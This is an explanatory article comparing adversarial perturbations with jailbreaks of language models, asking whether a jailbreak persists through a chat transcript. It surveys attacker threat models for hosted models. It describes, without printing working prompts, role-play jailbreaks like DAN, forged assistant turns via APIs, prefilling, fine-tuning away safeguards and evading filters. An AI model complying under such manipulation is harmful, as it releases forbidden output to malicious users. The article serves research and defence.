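# Jailbreaks and adversarial perturbations on language models: why a jailbreak can outlast a single query

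## What are adversarial perturbations, jailbreaks and chat sessions?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them, and much of it concerns inputs designed to make a model fail. An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, to one particular input that makes a model give a wrong or unwanted output. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT to produce output that its safety training and rules are meant to prevent.

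*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the usual example of a perturbation, in which a pattern too faint to notice is added to a photograph of a panda and an image classifier then labels the panda a gibbon. The mistake is limited to that picture, and the classifier labels the next unaltered photograph as it usually would. A jailbreak might target a restaurant's chatbot that has instructions to keep the chef's recipes secret. A customer wraps a request for the soup recipe in a long piece of role play, and the chatbot prints the recipe. The customer then asks in plain words for the bread recipe, and after that the cake recipe, and gets both.

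The classifier handles each picture separately, but the chatbot's later answers depend on the whole conversation so far. That includes the role play in the first message and the recipe in the first reply, so the effect of a jailbreak can in principle outlast the message that carried it.

### A small change to one image

Write x for an image, stored as a list of pixel values, and f(x) for the label that a classifier f gives it. The attacker looks for a change δ that meets two conditions:

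‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the overall size of the change, and ε is the limit on that size. One common choice is the max norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) gives 8/255 of the full range as an example limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses in advance which wrong label the model should give.

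Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered in this way, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the problem the other way round, fixing the wrong label and searching for the smallest change that would produce it. They found a barely visible change for every sample they tried on every network they studied. In one case AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole column of slightly altered pictures "ostrich". Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled, but changes roughly a sixteenth of that size, chosen to fool a particular model, reduced that model's accuracy to zero.

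Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple addition. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. Push every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, and the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however many pixels there are, while the total movement grows with n. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum moves by 7. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen inside them, and they turned the argument into an attack that takes a single step:

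δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error that training reduces, θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how each pixel affects the error, and the attack moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. In their demonstration ε was 0.007, which is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, once the network has rescaled the pixel values.

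The field is older than this work, although many later papers date it from here. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently arrived at much the same formulation as Szegedy's group, which limits the distance between the original sample and the altered one, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), a paper they had presented at a conference in 2013. The standard attack computes its δ for one x, although *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described a single pattern that fools a network on most natural images.

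### Why text is different

Words are discrete, unlike pixel values, which can change by small amounts. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, describes two difficulties that result. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and a gradient with respect to a word has no direct meaning, because "film" can't be shifted slightly toward another word the way a grey pixel can be made slightly lighter.

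Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that an indistinguishable change "lacks a clear analog in text". A reader can always see that two strings differ. In one of their examples, a review told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. A classifier judged the review negative, but judged it positive after "film" became "films".

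Morris and colleagues proposed replacing the norm with four constraints that an attack on text may have to satisfy, depending on the setting: the altered text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, shares most of its characters with the original, and does not look tampered with. They then checked two published attacks that swap words for synonyms. Judges rated whether the meaning had survived on a five-point scale, where 4 meant they agreed that it had, and the attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. When Morris and colleagues tightened the rules on one of the attacks until people mostly accepted its output, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A success rate for an attack on text therefore means little without knowing what the attacker was allowed to change. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreak research almost always allows the attacker to change anything.

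### Language models and refusal training

A large language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a word or part of one. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Chatbot software produces all its text by repeatedly picking one of these tokens, adding it to the end and running the model again on the longer sequence.

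Developers first train the model to predict the next token on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model continues documents well but is a poor assistant, partly because internet text contains few instructions followed by answers (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). Developers address this with two further kinds of training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which outputs they prefer, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and then they adjust the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes both steps in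 more detail.

Refusal training is the part of this process in which developers make the model likely to refuse certain categories of harmful request. The model can still produce the harmful material, but a plain request is less likely to elicit it. The same request worded differently may have a different chance of succeeding.

The system prompt is text that the company running a chatbot places before the conversation to set the chatbot's role and rules. It can be long or a single line, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take in at once.

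### Jailbreaks, from role play to optimised suffixes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack in terms of a prompt P that asks for something the model was trained to refuse. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The definition does not limit how much P′ may differ from P.

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. Soon after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, users began posting prompts on blogs and social media that drew forbidden answers from it. The best known, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, gives the model dense instructions for playing a character of that name. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023 and counted 1,405 jailbreaks among them. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the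 length of ordinary shared prompts, which is too long to count as a small change to a question.

A second method appeared in 2023, when Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson used a computer search to find a suffix, a string that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model more likely to comply. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* links the work to attacks on image classifiers that Fredrikson and others had studied in 2020. Like those attacks, the search used gradients, and it ran on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The group then tried the attack on ChatGPT and was surprised that it also worked.

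The two terms overlap because an optimised suffix of this kind is built as an adversarial perturbation and works as a jailbreak. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still has one list of attacks for predictive AI, such as a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and another for generative AI. The predictive list includes evasion attacks, which use altered inputs on a finished model, and the generative list includes direct prompting attacks.

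### How a chat service produces a reply

From the user's side a chat looks like a conversation with something that remembers. The machinery is simpler than that:

1. The user sends a message. The application puts together one long text: the system prompt, every earlier message and reply in order, and the new message at the end. As Carlini and colleagues describe, it inserts special markers to show who wrote each part and finishes with a marker that opens the model's turn.
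2. Software converts the text into tokens. If there are too many for the context window, the service has to leave out or condense some of the earlier material.
3. The model computes probabilities for the next token from all the tokens before it. Software picks one and adds it to the text.
4. Step 3 repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.
5. The application displays the reply and adds it to the transcript, the full text of the conversation so far. The next message starts again at step 1 with a longer text.

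In symbols, the reply to the k-th message is a sample

rₖ ~ p_θ( · | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, uₖ)

where s is the system prompt, the u's are the user's messages, the r's are the model's replies and θ again stands for the weights. The weights are the same at every turn. A company may later train on conversations it has stored, but that produces a new version of the model and has no effect on the chat in progress. Services often keep intermediate results from the earlier part of a transcript to avoid computing them twice, which saves money and leaves the dependence on the text as it was. Where a product lets the model search the web or run programs, the results go into the same running text.

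A jailbreak can therefore affect later replies in a session only through the transcript. After a successful first attempt, the transcript contains the attacker's message and r₁, the model's harmful answer, and every later reply depends on both. The formula does not determine how much more likely they make the model to comply again, which has to be measured experimentally.

A new conversation drops all of it. The first reply depends only on s and the new first message, with the same θ, as if the jailbreak had never happened. The exception is a product with a memory feature, which saves notes from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker writes only the user's messages and cannot edit earlier turns, as do Carlini and colleagues. Not every route to a hosted model (one that a provider runs and customers reach over the internet) enforces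 this restriction.

### Success rates, judges and access

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the harmful content the attacker wants. Papers differ in what they count as an attempt. Morris and colleagues, working on classifiers, count the share of inputs for which the attack can find any successful alteration, however long the search. Someone who types one jailbreak into one chat window has different odds because they try only once. If each try works 10% of the time and the tries are independent, ten tries succeed at least once about 65% of the time, so the same attack's success rate can be reported as 10% or 65%.

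A judge, which can be a person, a program or a model, decides whether an output is harmful. Carlini and colleagues used a very simple one, a program that checked the output for a chosen offensive word. Wei and colleagues sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and did not score the answers for accuracy. Later work commonly uses another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues list problems with this. Many such judges count any response that is not a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. An attack that fools the target may also fool the judge. A defence that uses the same judge as its filter will score perfectly by construction. The first problem is especially relevant to follow-up questions, because a model that keeps chatting pleasantly without providing anything useful would still count as jailbroken.

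Results also depend on what the attacker can see. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal values, and so its gradients. Biggio and Roli treat this full knowledge as the worst case, useful for bounding the damage from above. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Biggio and Roli add that even this attacker knows something, such as what the system is for and roughly what kind of data went into it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks with intermediate access, which need only the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens.

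An ordinary customer of a hosted chatbot has black-box access, so they can't directly use the one-step formula above, which requires a gradient. They can develop an attack on a different model whose weights are public and hope it works on the chatbot too, or try wordings by hand, as ChatGPT's first users did.

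## How does a jailbreak differ from a perturbation of one input?

The altered panda photograph and the restaurant jailbreak differ in goal, constraint, scope and duration. Whoever altered the photograph wanted the model to make a mistake and had to keep the change under a size limit. The pattern suited that one photograph, and its effect ended with one label. The restaurant customer wanted a forbidden answer and could type anything. The role play might work for other requests too, and its effect continued through the conversation.

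Real attacks combine these four differences in various ways, though people often assume that an attack written in free text must also be reusable and long-lasting. Only duration is directly relevant to whether a jailbreak outlasts the query that carried it.

### An error or a forbidden answer

Shayegani and colleagues distinguish the two by the attacker's goal. In their account, attacks on classifiers try to make the model select a wrong output, whereas jailbreaks try to release unsafe output. The wrong label "gibbon" is of no use to an attacker in itself, but the customer needs the soup recipe and needs it to be right. A jailbreak therefore relies on the model's accuracy, while a perturbation makes the model inaccurate.

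NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes a similar division in its taxonomy of attacks. An "integrity violation" makes a system perform badly at what its owner built it for. For generative models, NIST adds "misuse enablement", which means getting around technical restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use.

The distinction between jailbreaks and adversarial perturbations is less sharp in practice. A jailbroken reply is also an error to the developer, who trained the model to refuse. Automated searches for jailbreaks are also targeted attacks of the older kind, except that they aim for a fixed string instead of a wrong label. Attackers have no formula for "harmful", so, as Rando and colleagues describe, they raise the probability that the reply will open with a phrase of agreement and hope that the rest follows.

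Some people who attack classifiers have a practical goal, such as getting phishing webpages past a detector. In a study NIST cites, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing webpage detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of the gradient methods common in the research literature.

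### A bounded change or any text at all

A perturbation has a size limit because the attacker's goal is to make the classifier mislabel the picture. With no limit, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would be correct to label it a gibbon. Rando and colleagues give the same reason for the norm in the standard definition. They note that swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers use a small distance as a stand-in for "a person would still see the same thing".

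A perturbation δ of an image x succeeds when the classifier's output f(x + δ) differs from the correct label of x, so success depends on the original image. For a jailbreak, success depends only on whether the model's reply M(p) to a prompt p falls in H, the set of outputs that the provider forbids. Instructions for building a bomb are just as forbidden after ten pages of fiction as after a short question, so researchers have no obvious reason to limit p.

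Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker can paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it. The reply then falls in H, but the attacker has learned nothing. A meaningful jailbreak must produce material that the attacker didn't supply, so the definition has to refer to the input again.

Researchers could still limit the attacker. Rando and colleagues suggest toy versions of the problem in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length, or make only bounded changes to a sentence. They also report a view that jailbreaks look harder than perturbations mainly because researchers have skipped such toy problems and gone straight to realistic attackers.

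Some jailbreaks would satisfy even a strict limit on distance from the original prompt. NIST describes an attack on chatbots that replaces a forbidden word with a picture of it made from keyboard characters. The two prompts mean the same thing, so by a measure of meaning the distance between them is zero. NIST discusses this case among evasion attacks, alongside altered images and sound recordings. But its list of jailbreak methods includes swapping a word for a synonym, which is what the attacks on film-review classifiers did. The same edit can be classified as either an evasion attack or a jailbreak, depending on the attacker's goal.

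At the other extreme, the attacker may change the model itself, which someone typing into a hosted chatbot can't do. Rando and colleagues note that changing the model would be a pointless attack on a classifier, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate. Against a language model it is a real attack, because the attacker doesn't mind damaging the model's other abilities as long as the model outputs the forbidden information.

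### Scope and duration in symbols

A per-instance attack is one that the attacker must construct afresh for each input:

for each x there is a δ(x) with ‖δ(x)‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ(x)) ≠ f(x)

A universal attack reverses the order, so that the change comes first and the inputs afterwards:

there is one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − α of inputs x

Here α is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. The order matters because δ(x) can depend on x. A per-instance attacker has to see the picture and then run a search, while a universal attacker can prepare δ in advance and give it to other people. A universal δ works on most pictures, but having a change that works for each picture does not guarantee that a universal δ exists, since the changes that fool a classifier on two different pictures may have nothing in common.

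According to NIST, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found their universal pattern for images by optimising one pattern over a sample of pictures in succession until it caused errors on most of them. The resulting patterns also caused errors in networks with other architectures, which suggests that different networks trained for the same task have similar boundaries between classes.

Universal triggers, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2019, are the equivalent for text. In NIST's description they are prefixes or suffixes that produce the response the attacker wants whatever the rest of the input contains. Let q be a harmful request, H(q) the set of replies that give what q asks for, and let square brackets join pieces of text. A universal jailbreak text t then satisfies

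M([t; q]) ∈ H(q) for at least a share 1 − α of requests q

The same condition covers a suffix if t goes after q.

Session persistence, meaning continued compliance in the conversation where a jailbreak succeeded, needs a different object. Let h be an opening exchange, made up of the attacker's first message and the model's harmful reply:

there is an h such that M([h; q]) ∈ H(q) for at least a share 1 − β of later requests q

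The model samples its replies, so the share here counts repeated tries as well as different requests.

This condition has the same logical form as the one for a universal text. Both fix a text first and then cover most requests, so h is in effect a long prefix, which is one reason to think persistence is nothing new. The difference is that an attacker has to attach δ or t to every new input, whereas the chat software attaches h automatically at every turn, as long as the transcript fits in the context window, and the attacker can type q in plain words.

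An exchange h also contains the model's reply. A user who controls only the user's messages cannot write that reply, so they have to either get the model to produce it or imitate it themselves. Shayegani and colleagues describe an early attack that imitated the reply, in which researchers tried to extract people's email addresses from ChatGPT. Direct requests had stopped working, and so had a single jailbreak prompt. The researchers then added a made-up statement in which ChatGPT appeared to accept the jailbreak, in effect putting a fake h into one message, and the model gave out private information. Shayegani and colleagues class this as "context contamination", their term for preparing the context to make the attacker's desired output more likely later.

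The phrase "most later requests" doesn't specify which requests count. A follow-up query is related if it builds on the first answer, as the bread recipe does after the soup recipe, and unrelated if it asks about a new harmful subject, such as the chef's home address. An exchange might easily satisfy the condition for related queries but fail it for nearly all unrelated ones.

The condition also lacks a baseline, because a model may answer some harmful questions when a user simply asks. The persistence lift supplies one:

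L = P(M([h; q]) ∈ H(q)) − P(M([q]) ∈ H(q))

The first term is the chance of getting an answer to q after a successful jailbreak, and the second is the chance of getting one by asking q plainly in a new conversation. Suppose the restaurant's chatbot gives the bread recipe to 30% of people who just ask, and to 80% of those who have tricked it into revealing the soup recipe. The lift is 50 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the jailbroken conversations would overestimate it as 80 points.

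### Two kinds of attack, or one?

If a jailbreak switched a model from a guarded state to an unguarded one, there would be a good case for treating it as a separate kind of attack. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the jailbreak as AML.T0054 in its public catalogue of attack techniques. insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*, a third-party page with the same entry number, describes the attacker as putting the model "in a state where it will freely respond to user input". Taken literally, this is session persistence with β close to zero and no restriction on q.

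MITRE's current wording is more careful. The July 2026 version of its catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020), describes attackers inducing a model to ignore or override its safety behaviour to elicit outputs it should withhold. The definition no longer mentions a "state", and MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, a page in a companion catalogue of defences, also uses the newer wording. The sentence after the definition still reflects some of the older idea, since it begins "Once jailbroken".

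The newer wording describes the mechanism more accurately. A jailbreak in a chat doesn't change the model's weights, so any "state" can only be the transcript. MITRE also counts changes to a model's weights as jailbreaks, and "state" would be accurate for those because the altered copy behaves differently in every conversation.

Other ATLAS entries also describe how long an attack's effects can last. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a model's input, and the effects can last throughout a session. Another entry covers malicious instructions in a chat thread that change the model's behaviour for the rest of the thread. If several people share the thread, as in a workplace channel with an AI agent, one person's message can affect the replies the others get. A third entry covers instructions that get into a product's memory feature and carry over into future chats. In these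 entries, MITRE describes what can happen but does not report how often it does.

Other definitions give less support to the idea that a jailbreak differs in kind from a perturbation of one input. *Attack Atlas* (2024), an unrelated taxonomy for people who test AI systems, defines a jailbreak as a prompt that "bypasses all safeguards". The taxonomy covers only single-turn attacks, so this definition concerns one prompt and the output it causes, though the wording could suggest that safeguards are either all on or all off.

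NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that induces "misclassification or misbehavior" in a finished model. It defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user meant to get around restrictions on outputs. A reworded harmful request can fit both definitions. Neither definition specifies a size limit, a number of requests or a length of time. NIST treats scope separately, and says that attacks on generative models, like those on predictive ones, may work in a single setting or be universal, and may or may not transfer to other models.

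That arrangement supports the view that there is one kind of attack with several independent properties, and many researchers write as if this were so. Rando and colleagues define jailbreaks as adversarial text inputs that bypass safeguards. Even Shayegani and colleagues, who distinguish errors from unsafe outputs, list jailbreaks as one of the two prevalent types of adversarial attack on text-only models.

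Whether an attack can be reused doesn't distinguish a jailbreak from a perturbation. Universal perturbations are designed to be reused, while many jailbreak methods have to start again with each request. In one automated method that NIST describes, an attacker model proposes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer and the attacker model tries again. The resulting prompt is fitted to one request, although it sometimes works on other models. The Crescendo attack begins with harmless-looking messages and escalates over several turns, adapting to the conversation.

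Jailbreaks and perturbations of one input have different goals, which explains why they have different constraints. This seems a reasonable basis for using two names, but it does not imply that a jailbreak will be reusable or that it will last.

### Are jailbreaks a harder problem?

Rando and colleagues consider jailbreaks a kind of adversarial example, but one that is much harder to deal with. They point out that even the bounded problem for images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

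Jailbreaks are hard to evaluate partly because success is hard to define. A researcher can check an attack on a classifier by comparing two labels, but even people can misjudge whether a jailbreak worked. Non-experts, for example, struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would produce a working design. Researchers also have no common test if they set no limit on what the attacker can do. Two defences may each survive the attacks their own designers thought of, but those results don't show which defence is stronger.

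Strong attacks are also harder to find for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker can follow the gradient on an image and reliably get close to the worst case. Rando and colleagues judge that automated search over text is close to random search, because text is discrete and the target phrase is only a proxy for harm. They wrote in 2025 that people still found better attacks by hand. This makes it harder for defenders to generate the worst attacks automatically and train against them. For images, a defender can sometimes prove that no change smaller than ε will alter a label, but that form of proof doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which have no ε.

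It is also hard to tell whether defenses have improved. Providers update hosted models unannounced, so an attack that worked last month may now fail because of a general improvement or because of a patch against that one prompt. A model that refuses every request would pass any safety test, so evaluations also need to measure usefulness, which is hard to do.

Some researchers have replied that jailbreaks might be the simpler problem. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole and never for a picture of a cat, so the right answer depends on the input. A language model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for explosives, in every context, so nobody needs to work out what the correct answer would have been.

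Rando and colleagues report this argument and answer that the same knowledge can take many forms. An attacker can also break a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, then combine the answers. They are equally doubtful about methods that search a model's internal values for a direction that signals unwanted behaviour, to block that behaviour everywhere. Researchers once used similar methods to detect adversarial images, but newer attacks got past the detectors.

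The argument for simplicity works best where the forbidden output is narrow and fixed. The restaurant could compare each reply with its recipes and block any close match, whatever came earlier in the conversation. The argument is weaker for a general assistant, which has to stay useful. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner may want the same paragraph, so a provider who wants to serve the teacher has to consider the context. Split requests are especially hard to handle over a long conversation, because the replies together can fall in H even if no single reply does.

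### Form does not settle scope or duration

A few cases are enough to test the idea that free text goes with wide reuse and small changes with narrow reuse.

| Form of the input | Made for one input or request | Works on many |
|---|---|---|
| Small change under a size limit | The altered panda | A universal pattern that causes errors on most images |
| Short added string | A suffix that a search finds for one request | A universal trigger that works whatever text accompanies it |
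| Free text | A prompt that an attacker model rewrites until one request succeeds | A role-play prompt that people share online, such as DAN |

No cell is empty, so the form of an attack doesn't determine its scope. Free-text attacks may still tend to have wider scope, because text has room for general instructions, such as a character to play, that a faint pattern of pixels has no obvious way to carry. Yet some of the shortest inputs have the widest scope. NIST describes attackers who tamper with a model's training data so that a single word or phrase later acts as a universal jailbreak.

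How long an attack lasts depends heavily on the system that receives it. A DAN prompt would stay in a chat's transcript, but a translation tool that processes each message separately would not carry it over to the next message. Similarly, a universal pattern affects the next photograph only if the attacker adds it again.

A perturbation can also last if the altered object stays where the model will encounter it. NIST cites researchers who put black and white stickers on road signs and caused an image classifier to mislabel the signs under a range of physical conditions. A sticker keeps causing errors as long as it is on the sign, though the classifier itself has not changed. A jailbreak lasts in much the same way, by remaining in the transcript without changing the model.

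Shayegani and colleagues give a hypothetical example that blurs nearly all the usual distinctions between jailbreaks and perturbations. A dishonest seller hides adversarial text or images in a product page, and a shopper's AI browser assistant becomes more likely to recommend the product after reading the page. Like an attacker on a classifier, the seller wants a wrong output and may use an altered image to get it. But the hidden content acts through the assistant's context and can affect what it writes afterwards, and the victim is the user.

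Scope and duration can also substitute for each other. An attacker with a slow per-instance method needs to use it only once if the resulting h makes the model answer most later questions, so within that conversation the method is as useful as a universal one. An attacker with a reusable text t doesn't need persistence, since they can paste t in front of every request. Both attackers get answers to many harmful questions, but the provider can remove h by closing the conversation, whereas t will work just as well in the next one.

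## What can an attacker do with only query access to a hosted model?

A provider runs conversations on its own computers, so it can close them. It also keeps the weights private and makes the final decision on whether to answer. Security researchers describe such a situation with a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend, and what the defender sees and controls.

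Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of hosted models and sorted attackers into six classes. One class, the "query-only user", is an ordinary customer with bad intentions who has black-box access and a limited number of queries.

This attacker wants answers that the provider forbids, and usually wants many of them for little work. The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who tries to minimise effort and find attacks that carry over to other prompts, tasks and models.

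An attacker who can't see the weights or the filters can still learn a good deal by querying the model. Zhou and colleagues cite a tool that used only eight queries to identify which of 42 model versions an application was using, with over 95% accuracy. They also cite work in which simple text queries reliably extracted system prompts, including from commercial products. An attacker who knows which model it is can look for an existing jailbreak or practise attacks on a similar model.

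An attacker with only query access can type anything, read the reply or refusal, and try again in the same chat or a new one. Each try takes time, may cost money, and carries some risk of losing the account. According to Zhou and colleagues, an automated method in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the prompt needs only about twenty queries.

### The single-prompt objective

Most research reduces the attacker's problem to finding one good prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SELFDEFEND*, give a typical formula:

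sup over P of Pr[ JUDGE(R, G) = True ], where R ~ LLM(P)

Here G is the harmful goal, P is any string of tokens, and R is the reply the model samples in response to P. The supremum, "sup", is the highest probability any prompt can reach or approach. Wang and colleagues assume black-box access, a goal fixed in advance and a judge that is always right.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DOUBTPROBE*, add a filter, DEF, that the attacker can't inspect:

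sup over P of Pr[ DEF(P) = Pass and JUDGE(R) = True ]

Suppose 30% of disguised requests get past the filter, and the model gives a harmful answer to 40% of those. The attack then succeeds 12% of the time. In Yin and colleagues' set-up, the service withholds the model's reply until the filter has decided, and sends a refusal if the filter blocks the prompt. The attacker sees only the final response and may not know whether the filter or the model stopped the attack, which makes the prompt harder to improve.

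Both formulas measure how well the best prompt works, but not how hard it is to find. A prompt that works 90% of the time but takes 100,000 queries to find scores higher than one that works 80% of the time and takes a minute to write. The goal is also fixed, so someone with 50 questions has 50 separate problems, and a prompt that solves all of them gets no higher score for doing so.

For persistence, the main gap is that the formula stops at the first reply. It is possible to treat the whole transcript as P, but on a chat website the attacker doesn't choose all of that text, because the model wrote part of it. A closer description gives the attacker a strategy σ, meaning a rule for choosing each message in light of everything that has happened so far:

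max over σ of E[ number of goals among G₁, …, G_m that the model answers ], with total cost ≤ B

The budget B covers construction, queries and replacement accounts. With this objective, a first success may be worth more than the answer it produces, because it may raise the chance of getting the next one.

Experiments mostly use the narrower version. In *SoK*, a separate review of 272 papers, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 20 attacks on 11 models, all in single-turn exchanges. Some of these attacks send many queries while searching for a prompt, but the queries don't form one continuing conversation, so compliance can't build up. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that multi-turn attacks need a persistent session and that checking each turn separately isn't enough to stop them.

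### Who writes the transcript?

On a chat website, the provider's software normally keeps the transcript. The user adds messages, and the replies are ones the model really gave.

With many programming interfaces (APIs), the customer's program sends the whole conversation with every request, as a list of messages labelled "system", "user" or "assistant", and the model writes the next reply. This is useful to developers, who may need to shorten a long conversation, correct it, or move it over from another company's model. But it also lets the customer write anything under the "assistant" label.

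On a website, someone who wants a series of phishing emails has to jailbreak the model to get the first one. Through an API of this kind, they can write the opening exchange h themselves, pairing a request for a phishing email with an "assistant" reply that supplies one copied from elsewhere. A forged h may work less well than a real one, since its wording is not the model's own. If it does work, an API customer can use even their first query to exploit any tendency the model has to keep complying after a success.

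The restaurant from the earlier example could have the same problem even if it gives no one direct access to the API. If its web page stores the conversation in the diner's browser and sends it back with each new message, a diner can edit the chatbot's earlier replies before they reach the server.

A trust boundary separates parties, or pieces of data, that shouldn't trust each other by default. Zhou and colleagues draw one inside the model's context, between the developer's instructions, the user's input and outside material such as web pages. They note that current models have no place to enforce this boundary, because everything arrives as tokens in a single sequence. Earlier replies are also untrusted when the customer supplies them. The "assistant" label doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, and a provider can be sure only if it stored the reply itself or checks it against its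 logs. Forged history is a practical concern, since Zhou and colleagues also describe a published attack that fills the context with hundreds of invented dialogues.

API customers often write the system prompt as well. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool advertised on BreachForums, a cybercrime site. The security firm Cato Networks said the tool appeared to be a wrapper around xAI's Grok, with a system prompt that instructed the model to bypass its own safeguards.

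Developers can also easily turn a chat website into an API. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to chat websites and other AI products as unofficial APIs. They traced 1,588 routes from these projects to the underlying services, and half of the routes rebuilt prompts or conversation histories. Of the 62 services whose terms were available, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Hou and colleagues studied unpaid use and did not count jailbreaks.

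### Features that widen access

Some APIs return token probabilities, usually as logarithms. Hong and colleagues call this gray-box access. It lets an attacker detect progress that isn't visible in the text. Suppose rewording a prompt raises the chance that a reply opens with agreement from 0.1% to 0.3%. An attacker who sees only text would get about one such reply per thousand queries before the change and three after it, so they would need thousands of queries to notice the difference. An attacker who sees the probabilities can notice it after one query with each wording.

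Zhou and colleagues report that providers have restricted this feature, along with logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Providers did this to prevent theft of model parameters, after researchers used these outputs to recover one layer of some OpenAI models for less than $20. The restriction presumably hinders jailbreak searches too.

With prefilling, the customer writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there, whereas a forged earlier reply comes before the question. Zhou and colleagues cite simple attacks that combined prompt templates, random search and features such as prefilling, and succeeded almost every time on many safety-trained models. Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling and fine-tuning from their threat model so that their tests measure the model's own behaviour. This is sensible for comparing models,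 but it understates the risk on any service that offers these features.

Fine-tuning gives an attacker the most power because it changes the model's weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. In an early demonstration cited by Zhou and colleagues, researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with 10 examples for less than $0.20. Providers can screen the uploaded data, but later researchers got past screening by encoding the harmful examples. Zhou and colleagues class fine-tuning customers separately from query-only users.

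### What the provider has and the attacker lacks

An attacker sees only the prompts and replies from their own accounts, while the provider sees those from every account and can notice if a hundred of them send the same strange paragraph. The provider can also add filters without announcing them, limit how fast an account sends queries, ban the account, or replace the model overnight. Hong and colleagues therefore treat test results on hosted models as measurements tied to a particular date.

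Cutting off access can be very effective. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review by the security company Trend Micro of the situation at the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho discuss malware that uses a commercial chatbot to write code during an attack. The malware has to contain an API key, the password that identifies a customer's program. Once the provider discovers the abuse and revokes the key, that part of the malware stops working.

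Bans are less effective against people who can easily get another account. Hou and colleagues found that 19.1% of the routes in their study could choose or rotate between accounts. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story, describes illicit sellers who offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some promise free replacement logins if the provider bans the first account, so a ban mostly just delays their customers. Spreading queries over several accounts also makes the queries harder for the provider to link, even though it has all the logs.

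None of these powers apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. The person running it has white-box access, writes the entire transcript and can retrain the model. The developer has no logs to inspect and no account to close. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 11,598 "uncensored" models of this kind.

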